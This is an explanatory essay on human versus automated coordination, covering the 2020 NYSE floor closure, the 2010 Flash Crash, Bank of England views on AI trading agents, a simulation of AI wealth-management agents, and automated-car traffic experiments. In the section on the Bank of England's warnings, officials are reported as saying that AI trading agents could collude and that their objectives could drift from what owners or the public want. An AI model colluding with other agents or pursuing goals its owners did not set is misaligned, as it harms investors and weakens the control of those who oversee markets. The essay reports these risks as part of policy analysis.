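The floor reopened in stages, starting on 26 May, when about 80 floor brokers came back, a quarter of the total according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. D-Orders returned with them, but market makers stayed remote. Auctions remained electronic, as NYSE (2020) announced. Some market makers returned on 17 June.

| Period in 2020 | Floor brokers and D-Orders | Market makers on the floor | Auctions run by hand |
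|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23 March | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| 23 March to 25 May | No | No | No |
| 26 May to 16 June | Fewer brokers, D-Orders available | No | No |
| From 17 June | Fewer brokers, D-Orders available | Some | Possible in some stocks |

Brogaard and colleagues compared the two stages of the reopening to look for the source of the floor's value. If that value lay entirely in D-Orders, market quality should have recovered in May, with little further improvement in June. If it depended on brokers and market makers meeting in person, some of the recovery should have come only in June. The researchers concluded that people pass on valuable information face to face that algorithms lack.

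If a broker announced that a client wanted to sell two million shares, others would sell first and push the price down. On the floor, the broker can instead quietly find out who might want to buy. An article in Markets Media suggested that such "color", loose and often anecdotal information about how easy a trade would be, was perhaps the most valuable thing human traders provided. Roesch gives a second reason, that clients can leave a broker some freedom in how to carry out an order.

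The June reopening can't fully isolate the effect of this kind of conversation. Market makers regained the ability to run auctions by hand when they rejoined the brokers, so any improvement could have come from their judgement. The rules also barred them from accepting spoken bids and offers (exchange notice, *NYSE Trading Floor Opens To Designated Market Makers*, Mondo Visione, 2020). People in the room could still exchange information, but masks, plexiglass and a half-empty floor made this a weak version of normal trading.

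### Were the Nasdaq stocks a fair comparison?

Nasdaq lists more technology companies, which coped better with lockdowns than many of the manufacturers and retailers on the NYSE. Hu and Murphy point out that supply-chain problems may have kept uncertainty higher for NYSE companies after the floor closed. Comparing NYSE stocks with Nasdaq stocks of similar size would not remove this difference, which could widen spreads and increase pricing errors on the NYSE even if closing the floor had no effect.

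The pandemic continued after the floor began to reopen on 26 May, so the reopenings partly separate the effects of the closure from those of the pandemic. Effects of the closure should have shrunk as people came back. Only about half of the 4-basis-point increase in closing-price jumps disappeared after the reopening, which suggests that the closure did not cause all of it. But only a quarter of the brokers returned at first, so the increase might not have fully disappeared even if the closure had caused all of it.

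The NYSE also has a financial interest in its floor. Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders brought in between $52 million and $101 million in fees in 2018, out of a reported $149 million from all auctions. During the closure, the NYSE reported that its auction prices had become less stable without the floor but were still better than those of exchanges without market makers. Nasdaq's chief economist argued in an article for Markets Media that Nasdaq's closing prices held up better under stress. Neither exchange is neutral, which is a good reason to rely on the academic studies, although they disagree too.

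Before the closure, current and former employees told The Information that the exchange could not replicate floor brokers' part of the closing auction electronically, which might drive trading to Nasdaq. SIFMA looked at the data up to the end of April and decided that it was too early to identify any lasting effect. Even a stable market share would be weak evidence of quality, because the closing auction for an NYSE stock takes place only on the NYSE, so dissatisfied investors had few alternatives.

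### The closing auction became easier to predict

Hu and Murphy reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the closing auction, when floor brokers were most active. Before the floor closed, the exchange had matched only 56% of the auction's eventual volume five minutes before the end. Without the floor, it had matched 84% by then. The gap between the provisional price at that point and the final price shrank by 31%, or about one percentage point of the share price. There was no comparable change on Nasdaq, and the improvement disappeared when the floor brokers returned in May.

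Much of this follows almost automatically, because investors who could no longer use D-Orders had to commit earlier, so the published figures included their orders sooner. That still benefited everyone else, who had previously been making decisions with a third of the auction hidden. It also shows that the rules around the floor had a drawback, whatever the floor traders themselves contributed.

The final prices are harder to interpret. They jumped further from the preceding market price while the floor was closed, but Hu and Murphy argue that a jump is an error only if it later reverses, since otherwise it may reflect new information. Between 2011 and 2018, about two-thirds of the average closing jump on the NYSE reversed by the next morning, compared with roughly a third on Nasdaq. Their 2020 draft found no significant change in these reversals during the closure. The published version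 of *Vestigial Tails?* draws a firmer conclusion, citing the closure as evidence that late orders through floor brokers make closing prices less efficient.

Both studies could be right, because floor traders may improve trading during the day while their privileges make the auction worse. Hu and Murphy accept the evidence that spreads widened but explain it differently. Some market-making firms also have floor trading operations, and the brokers' special access to the auction may subsidize these firms' narrow spreads during the day. On this account, spreads widened partly because the firms lost income, whether or not conversations on the floor had ever been useful.

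Another privilege, the "parity" rule, lets floor brokers trade ahead of electronic orders that arrived earlier. Its suspension also coincided with people leaving the building. A cleaner experiment would keep the floor open and give every investor the same order types. If market quality stayed the same, the floor's benefit would be due to the people and their information.

D-Orders may not need many people. NYSE (2020) reported that by early June, with the floor still mostly empty, they had nearly regained their previous share of the auction. Hu and Murphy suggest abolishing D-Orders, or at least including them in the published figures from the start.

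The loss of information from floor traders more plausibly explains the wider spreads than what happened in the auction, but it shows a limitation of the algorithms used in 2020. Those programs could not ask another trader whether a client might want a large block of shares. AI agents that use language can, though brokers might not trust them with a client's plans. The study therefore supports keeping a channel for this kind of information, but gives less reason to think that only people could ever use it.

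### Ordinary trading and emergencies

Spreads and pricing errors measure how well a market works on average. The closure suggests that a small minority of human traders improved that average, which is evidence against the assumption that removing people always reduces friction. It does not show whether people prevent crashes, because the algorithms kept working throughout and nobody had to step in. A market could also have slightly wider spreads yet be less likely to collapse.

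The human skill most relevant in an emergency hardly affects these averages, because it is needed only on the rare days when the algorithm fails. Michael Blaugrund, the exchange's chief operating officer, explained in the Markets Media article on "color" that, with the floor closed, no human market maker would step in if an algorithm could not open trading in a stock.

Even with people on the floor, the NYSE's closing auction was vulnerable to some kinds of stress. Hu and Murphy studied days when several types of options and futures expire together, which brings a surge of orders. For each standard deviation of additional early volume, the provisional price moved about 14 basis points further from the final one on the NYSE, but only 3 on Nasdaq. The NYSE's provisional prices were also far less accurate than Nasdaq's during the turmoil of early 2020, just before the floor closed.

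The closure also reverses the usual argument for keeping people as insurance, because here machines were the backup. A virus removed every floor broker on the same day because they all worked in one crowded room, whereas the earlier example of 80 machines and 20 people assumed that people fail one at a time. The machines kept the market open at a somewhat higher cost to investors.

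## The 2010 Flash Crash and trading between computers

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Unlike the closure of the New York floor, which tested ordinary trading without some of its people, the Flash Crash was an emergency in a market where people and programs traded side by side. The people did not prevent the fall, which happened too fast for most of them to respond. A five-second automatic halt stopped it, and buyers then returned.

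### From the sell order to the halt

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to insure against a fall. Economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, as CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*.

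At 2:32 pm an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It left the sale to a program, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

Trading volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb. Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 1,800 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, it sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep them.

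| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The firm's program starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts while the program keeps selling. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
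| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's system halts trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |

High-frequency traders make small profits on very many trades. They will buy from a large seller, but they try to resell within minutes or seconds so that they hold almost nothing for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that these traders' pattern did not change when prices fell. So they stayed in the E-mini market without panicking, and continued a strategy that works only if someone else is willing to hold the contracts for longer.

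By 2:45 p.m., offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the fast traders were mostly selling to each other. They traded about 1,900 contracts a second, roughly half of all volume, and the selling program responded to that volume as if it came from real demand.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, had a rule that halted trading if the next trades would move the price too far. During the five-second halt, selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The size of the order therefore can't fully explain the crash, because the same program did much less harm once there were buyers who wanted to keep what they bought.

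### What the people did

The halt lasted five seconds, barely enough time for a person to notice it, let alone decide to buy, so some of the first new buyers were probably programs. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted accounts by how they traded, which does not reveal whether a person or a program placed each order. The halt mainly interrupted the chain of sales between fast traders. Over the next few minutes, slower buyers, including people, had time to see that shares had become cheap. Prices were close to their earlier level by about 3:10 p.m.

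People contributed most to the crash before it started. The same investment firm had sold a similar number of contracts on a day in the previous year. That time, it combined manual trading with several programs that took price and time into account, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000. This is the episode's closest comparison between a mixed method and a fully automated one, and the mixed method did better. But the market was calmer on that earlier day, and a program that slowed down when prices fell might have been just as safe.

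The crash in individual stocks is more worrying for anyone who relies on people as a backup. Many firms had built their trading systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could work out what was happening, and these systems stopped at about the same time. While people checked whether the data were right and whether the trades would stand, few firms were offering to buy. Some firms switched to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could keep up with only a small number of stocks.

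With so few real offers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, placeholder prices that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. In the earlier example of 80 machines and 20 people, the people could keep a system going if it needed only a few members. In the crash, each firm's caution was sensible, but the market needed far more capacity than the people in it could provide.

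People were more useful after the crash than during it. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all made at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40. They could do this because the trades were recorded and reversible, a fallback that does not require anyone to act quickly.

One person may also have exploited the programs. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with using software to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Such orders make other traders expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

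### When similar programs do not make prices swing more

The Flash Crash seems to confirm that similar programs make markets unstable. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) examined this using several years of data from a platform on which banks trade currencies with each other. For each trade in euros, dollars and yen, the data recorded whether a person or a computer had posted the price and whether a person or a computer had accepted it, so the researchers could separate trades between two people, between two computers, and between a person and a computer. Computers took part in almost no trades in 2003 but in more than half by the end of 2007.

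To find out whether the programs behaved alike, the researchers checked whether computers traded with each other as often as they would if traders were matched at random. For example, if computers post half of the prices and accept half of them, a quarter of trades should be between two computers. Computers traded with each other less often than they would have under random matching, probably because the programs were often on the same side of the market, and two traders who are both buying euros cannot trade with each other.

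Yet the researchers did not find that this similarity made prices more volatile. A 2009 version of their study found no sign that automated trading caused larger price swings, and found some association with smaller ones. The published paper concludes that the correlation did not appear to make the market work worse, "at least not on average".

Both findings can be true because programs that act alike sometimes correct a pricing error. Suppose €1 costs $1.20 and $1 costs ¥100. A euro should then cost ¥120, but banks are paying ¥121. Anyone can buy a euro through dollars for ¥120 and resell it for ¥121. Every program that detects this will sell euros for yen, and their sales push the price back towards ¥120. Chaboud and colleagues found that such gaps became less common as automated trading grew.

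An average can also hide a rare disaster, and a few years of trading may not include one.

The programs also had people to trade with. When the yen rose sharply on 16 August 2007, computers as a group sold dollars during the two steepest moves, and most of the buyers were people. In a fully automated market, programs with a different aim would have to take the other side of those trades. Market-making programs exist for this purpose and could do it, but on 6 May 2010 many of them stopped trading when they reached their firms' limits. The currency study is therefore good evidence that similar programs can be harmless in a mixed market, but weak evidence about a market without people.

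### The Bank of England's warnings about AI agents

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly narrow rules, but AI agents can read news, devise a strategy and carry it out. The Bank of England is concerned that these agents might all draw the same conclusion. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress (Breeden, 2026). She added that the danger would be greater if agents' objectives drifted away from what their owners or the public wanted.

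Her colleague Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, became more worried over the following months. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 11 November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had already discussed in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) how firms' use of AI models could threaten stability.

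The committee published its own assessment on 26 November in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It covered deposits and investments as well as trading. If agents move customers' money quickly, a bank that is losing deposits has less time to respond. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), this could happen even if every agent does what its owner wants. In the 2010 crash, too, the selling program and the fast traders' programs all worked roughly as their owners intended.

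So far, AI agents are some way from replacing traders. Breeden cites a review of practitioners' views by the Financial Markets Standards Board, in which trading firms reported using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The committee also considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in October gives a rough idea of how much freedom financial firms allow them:

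| Use of AI agents | Share of firms that answered in full |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover all financial services, so an agent that sorts customer complaints may count as much as one that trades bonds. They also give each firm equal weight, though one large firm could matter more than many small ones. Even so, the 2% supports the traders' view that nearly all agents still work under fairly close limits.

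Breeden doubts that people can supervise agents by approving everything they do, an approach she called "unlikely to be realistic". Her point is hard to dispute when trading reaches 1,900 contracts a second. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described her speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden still believes that a person must be accountable for each model, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞, 2026).

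Her doubt about people as supervisors does not settle whether they are useful as traders who might buy after a halt because shares look cheap.

### Halts, kill switches and separate markets

Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker usually halts trading when prices move too far, whoever caused the move, while a kill switch usually cuts off a particular program or firm. The Bank has not settled on either. It is working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank on Project Logos, a simulated market in which AI agents manage portfolios, to learn which of the agents' design features cause herding and which safeguards help. Researchers have begun to test the same thing in laboratory markets made up only of AI traders.

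The 2010 crash is evidence for trading halts that cover the whole market. The five-second halt, which stopped all trading in one futures market, worked. In the stock market, each firm's systems stopped separately while trading continued, which removed buyers and left sellers' orders to be filled at absurd prices. A kill switch that disabled only AI agents could have the same effect if many of them were buying. Halting everyone avoids this because nobody can sell either.

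In October 2016, early in the Asian morning, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A BIS report found that a halt in the futures market probably made things worse, because some banks' programs relied on futures prices and stopped offering to trade without them. The staff on duty at that hour also tended to be less experienced, so they may not have known what to do.

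Halts can also prompt the selling they are meant to stop, since investors who expect one may hurry to sell first. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the stock market early on two days. The breaker paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall, which left little room between the two. A short halt followed by an orderly reopening seems less likely to cause a rush than one that could keep investors from selling until the next day.

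In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) recommends segmented markets that preserve a human fallback as a different safeguard. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to predict the agents. Separate markets would keep some people practiced at trading, which a mixed market does not guarantee.

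But it would have to be fairly strict. Chilton describes how traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the 2010 disruption to other venues within minutes. Rules that stopped these traders would also stop the trading that keeps prices consistent, such as the currency trades that Chaboud and colleagues found beneficial. The human market might then be safer in a crisis but more expensive to trade in at other times.

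### Automated savings that sell together

Using a greater variety of AI models seems an obvious remedy for herding. Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, tested it in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) by simulating automated wealth management. Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses shares, checks the risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models. Price movements come from the records of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022.

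The simulated agents think very much alike. Kohli calculates how many fully independent investors would produce the same swings in opinion as a very large number of agents:

**1 / {(1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]}**

Here *h* is the part of a view that depends on the individual client (0.4), and *c* is the part of the remainder that all AI models share (0.48). *H* is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, which measures how concentrated the market is. The largest provider has 80.5% of users and *H* is 0.66, so the result is about 2, meaning that the views of millions of clients vary only as much as those of two investors. With an unlimited number of equally small providers, the result would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still share much of their view.

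However, more variety among providers did almost nothing to prevent market-wide selling. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days, and took the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. Replacing the real mix of providers with ten equal ones changed that figure by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

When agents hold the same opinion about stocks, they usually move money from one stock to another. If every agent prefers Apple to Exxon, Apple rises and Exxon falls, but the market as a whole may hardly move. The whole market falls only if agents sell stocks in general, and in the simulation this selling comes mostly from automatic rules that limit clients' risk.

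Half of the agents sell shares if the client's portfolio becomes too volatile. The limit depends on how much of the client's money is normally in shares, and is 12% a year for a client with 60% and 18% for one with 90%. A portfolio with 60% in shares is about 60% as volatile as the market, and one with 90% is about 90% as volatile, so both reach their limits when market volatility is about 20%. The agents of cautious and bold clients therefore start selling at almost the same time, whichever company built them. Their sales can raise volatility further and trigger more selling.

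The remedies that worked changed these rules or how agents carried them out.

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst five-day falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| Large random differences added to agents' views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on agents' combined daily trading once it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Different risk limits and other trigger settings | −52% |
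| The last three together | −63% |

The cap works like a circuit breaker for agents only. Its strictest version reduced the falls by 59% but was in force on more than half of all days. A looser cap, combined with varied triggers and slower trades, was needed on fewer than 1% of days. Adding these measures had no measurable cost for clients.

Varying the settings worked best for volatility limits. It did little for rules that trigger a sale after a client has lost 15%, because those rules already take effect at different times. A client with 90% in shares reaches that loss when the market has fallen by about 17%, and a client with 30% in shares only after a fall of 50%. Spreading the sales over several days helped more for these rules.

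Having many providers still helps when one of them fails. When Kohli fed false bad news to the provider with 80% of clients, the agents pushed the market down by about 1.05% at the worst point. The same error at one of ten equal providers caused a fall of 0.19%. When the false news reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference. A mixed-model group therefore protects against faults inside a model much better than against an outside event that all the models respond to in the same way.

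In a rough comparison using the simulation, redesigning the agents reduced market falls more than removing most of them did. When agents managed 15% of the market, the worst falls they caused were about 2.2%. At 5%, the worst falls were 1.4%, so removing two-thirds of the agents reduced the falls by only about a third. Changing the triggers, spreading trades and capping them reduced the falls by almost two-thirds without removing any agents. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by programs with the same views that reviewed each client once a month, staggering the reviews across clients.

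These numbers depend on Kohli's assumption about how selling moves prices, and no data on real AI wealth managers are available yet to check them. The model represents other investors only as a supply of buyers that recovers at a fixed rate, so they can't panic or decide that shares have become a bargain, the two human responses that would matter most in a crash. The model is therefore better evidence about how to design automated selling than about whether the people who remain in a market would steady it.

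## Traffic flow as automated cars replace human drivers

Traffic is a direct test of whether automation improves coordination. Experiments since 2008 suggest that even a few automated cars can smooth out the stop-and-go waves that human drivers create, but that fitting many more cars onto the same road requires almost every car to be automated. Most of this research measures how many cars get through and how steadily they move. There is much less evidence on whether automation reduces crashes.

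### How small delays become a jam

Traffic can jam without a bottleneck, as Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed in an experiment in Japan. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres around and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h, the Institute of Physics reported in *An accident?* (2008). Traffic flowed freely at first, but small changes in speed grew as they passed from car to car, until some cars briefly stood still. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) reports that some traffic engineers believe instead that every jam starts at a bottleneck, and that a "phantom" jam is one whose cause nobody has looked hard enough for.

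Reaction time explains much of this. Suppose a line of cars is moving at 8 metres a second and one slows to 6. The driver behind takes a second to react, getting 2 metres closer. To regain those 2 metres over the next two seconds, this driver has to slow to 5, which is 1 metre a second slower than the car ahead. The third driver therefore faces a drop of 3 metres a second instead of 2. If every driver corrects the same way, the drop grows by half at each car, and the fifth car has to stop. Engineers call such a line of cars *string-unstable*.

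Waves also need dense traffic. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the experiment with 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre ring in a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars, but jams appeared with 28, when the road space per car fell from 12.6 to 11.2 metres. The jams moved backwards at about 20 km/h, as they do on real expressways, because cars left at the front while others joined at the back. The way people drive matters too. On the first of the two days, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not fluctuate more as the ring filled up.

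### One controlled car among about twenty

If waves come from how people drive, changing how one car drives might be enough to stop them. Stern, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), using 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. A program could control the speed of one car while a person steered it. The researchers told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves. This instruction probably also made waves more likely.

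The program held a steady speed close to the traffic's average and slowed down only when the car ahead came too close. The gap in front grew when that car sped up and shrank when it braked, so the controlled car could keep going without passing the wave on. In a second run, a trained driver did the same by hand. In a third, a different program estimated the right speed from the car's own recent speeds instead of getting it from an observer.

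The table compares the best period of control in each run with the first period of waves, so it shows the method at its best.

| Control of the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, speed set by an observer | −81% | −42.5% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained driver, speed set by an observer | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Program that estimated the speed itself | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

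The trained driver's success suggests that the benefit came from a driving style that people can learn. A program's advantage is that it doesn't get impatient, so it can drive this way on every trip.

The runs also show why flow and safety need separate measures, since the traffic that looked more dangerous sometimes had the higher flow. The third run had far less hard braking but slightly fewer cars per hour. In the first run, flow peaked at 2,133 cars an hour after the researchers had switched the program off, when there were about 3 hard-braking events per car per kilometre, compared with 0.12 during the best period of control.

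### The 100-car test near Nashville

A ring has one lane and no exits, so drivers cannot overtake the controlled car or cut in front of it. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and companies, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every rush hour. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes the test as the largest experiment of its kind. The researchers added 100 partly automated cars to the morning traffic, and 276 cameras recorded every vehicle along 4.2 miles of road.

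In the system described in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central planner combined live traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A program in each car then overrode the car's normal cruise control to approach that speed. Human drivers still steered.

The clearest published result comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which tracked one of these cars, a Toyota RAV4, through a single traffic wave. Speed variance was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind the RAV4 than among those up to 1,400 metres in front. But waves began to reappear about 600 metres behind it, and over the full 1,400 metres behind, the variance was 5% higher than in front.

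This range helps to estimate how many controlled cars a highway would need. If cars in dense traffic are 25 metres apart and 4% of them are controlled, each lane has a controlled car every 625 metres. The researchers expected the test fleet to make up only 1–3% of traffic, too little for that spacing.

The effect of the whole fleet is harder to measure because nobody knows how traffic would have moved on the same mornings without it. Comparing different days is unreliable, especially because the weather was bad on the day without test cars. The researchers instead compared cars close behind a controlled car with cars further back. The closer cars had steadier speeds and used less fuel, but they were also slower on average. In a simulation based on real I-24 traffic, controlling 4% of cars improved fuel economy by 9%. The evidence that a controlled car smooths nearby traffic is fairly good,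 but the evidence for a benefit to the whole highway comes mostly from simulation.

The test also showed how a single fault can affect a whole controlled fleet. The planner's server went offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday. On the Thursday it responded slowly or not at all, because one of its database queries had become too demanding. Every car that relied on the planner lost its guidance at the same time. This did little harm, since each car could still follow the one ahead using its own sensors and had a driver ready to take over. A system that relied on the planner to prevent collisions would be much less able to tolerate such a fault.

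### Ordinary cruise control can make waves worse

The cars on I-24 smoothed traffic because researchers had changed their software. Commercial adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to follow the one ahead, may do the opposite. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 human-driven cars in the Chinese city of Hefei with a simulated line of cars using a model of commercial cruise control. Small changes in the first car's speed faded as they passed along the human line but grew into six bands of slow traffic in the simulated one. Fuel use in the simulations was 2.7 to 5 times as high, depending on the scenario.

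Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how following vehicles set their distance from the car ahead. Commercial systems keep a nearly constant time gap, so the distance grows in proportion to speed. People vary their gaps much more, and above a certain speed some leave considerably more room than a constant time gap would require. When the car ahead slows a little, a driver with spare room can let the gap shrink instead of braking. The controlled car on Stern and colleagues' ring used its gap the same way.

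An important weakness of the comparison is that the people were real and the machines were simulated. The simulation is plausible, since Zhou and colleagues cite road tests in which commercial systems amplified disturbances. But the human result seems to contradict the ring experiments, where people created the waves. Differences in traffic density, speed or road shape could explain this. A disturbance passes each car once on an open road, but repeatedly on a ring. If it grows by 2% at each car, it is only 64% larger after 25 cars, but 78 times as large after ten laps of a ring with 22 cars. A line of 25 human drivers might therefore look stable when a much longer one would not be.

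The share of automated cars alone is a poor predictor of how smoothly traffic will flow. One well-designed automated car in twenty can smooth traffic, but a road full of cars using ordinary cruise control might flow less smoothly than one full of human drivers.

### Why short gaps need nearly full automation

Smoothing waves mainly helps a road carry its usual traffic more steadily. For a road to carry far more traffic, cars have to follow each other more closely. If one car passes every two seconds, a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour. An automated car could follow 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead if that car sent it a radio signal the moment it braked, but a human-driven car without a transmitter can't send one.

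Suppose that an automated car keeps a short gap *a* behind another automated car, and that every other car keeps a longer gap *h*. If a share *p* of cars is automated and the cars are in random order, the chance that a car and the one ahead of it are both automated is *p* × *p*. The mean gap is then

**p²a + (1 − p²)h**

Dividing 3,600 seconds by the mean gap gives the number of cars per hour. The table uses *h* = 2 seconds and *a* = 0.8 seconds.

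| Automation share | Mean gap (seconds) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 1.99 | 1,810 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 2,120 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 3,500 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 4,500 |

Automating the first half of the cars brings 12% of the total gain in traffic flow, while automating the last tenth brings 37%. This calculation leaves out merging and lane changes, and assumes that traffic moves at a constant speed and all drivers keep the same gap. Real roads would carry fewer cars than calculated, particularly near junctions.

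The result also depends heavily on the cars being in random order. If automated cars drove together in long groups, almost all of them would follow another automated car. When half the cars are automated, the mean gap would then fall to 1.4 seconds, and the lane would carry about 2,570 cars an hour instead of 2,120. Grouping automated cars, perhaps in their own lanes, could therefore bring part of the gain much earlier without taking human drivers off the road.

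Two automated cars must also understand each other's signals to keep the short gap. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of the cars on a fully automated road, and each company's cars can communicate only with each other. Only one pair in five can then keep the short gap, and the lane carries about 2,050 cars an hour, slightly fewer than when half of the drivers are human but all the automated cars share a standard. A mixed-model group therefore needs common rules to gain from coordination. The companies could agree on a format for radio messages and still write different driving software, which would keep some protection against shared faults, though a flaw in the common format would still affect all of them.

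Hammond and colleagues tested a related problem with language models acting as drivers. The models all aimed to let an emergency vehicle pass but had been trained on different driving conventions. They usually failed to coordinate, while models without this training seldom failed. If one car pulls over to the left and another to the right, they can block an ambulance even though each is following its training perfectly. Language models don't drive most automated cars, so the failure rate is weak evidence about real roads. But the test shows that full automation does not guarantee coordination when the machines have learned different conventions.

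### Junctions without traffic lights

Automated cars could also save time at junctions, where traffic lights make cars wait even if nobody is crossing. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a replacement in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). It works like a booking system:

1. An approaching car sends a computer at the junction its expected arrival time, speed and route.
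2. The computer divides the junction into small squares and simulates which squares the car will occupy at each moment.
3. If no other car has booked any of those squares for the same moment, the computer accepts the request.
4. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again.

Cars from different directions can then pass through the gaps between each other, and in Dresner and Stone's simulations they waited far less than at traffic lights. *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres, 2019) also simulated coordinated cars, but without a central controller. The simulated road network had far more capacity than one with human drivers.

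People cannot follow bookings this precise, so Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for them. Automated cars could still book a route through a red light if the way was clear, but a human driver waiting at the light blocks every automated car behind. When five cars are ahead of an automated car, the chance that all five are also automated is 95% if 99% of cars on the road are automated. It falls to 59% if 90% are automated and to 3% if 50% are. The computer also has to keep a route clear for as long as its light is green, because any human driver might use it.

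Guni Sharon and Stone wrote in 2017 that the original system brings little benefit until about 90% of cars are automated. They proposed a version that uses road sensors to detect approaching human drivers, so that the computer does not reserve space for drivers who are not there. In simulation, this version reduced delays for automated cars even when they made up only 1% of traffic. The original system therefore needed nearly full automation partly because of its design, though the largest gains still require nearly all cars to be automated.

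Safety at such a junction depends on different things from its flow. Cars cross each other's paths with little time to spare. If one breaks down in the middle, others may already have booked the same squares, and the computer must cancel those bookings within moments. When traffic lights fail, drivers can slow down and take turns, which would be much harder for cars already crossing at speed.

### More capacity can mean longer journeys

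Even if automation lets every road carry more cars, it can lengthen journeys, because drivers choose their own routes. Negar Mehr and Roberto Horowitz proved this for networks of human-driven and automated cars in *How will the presence of autonomous vehicles affect the equilibrium state of traffic networks?* (2019). This can happen when automation increases the capacity of some roads by a larger proportion than others. A road that gains a lot of capacity attracts drivers, who then crowd the roads leading to and from it.

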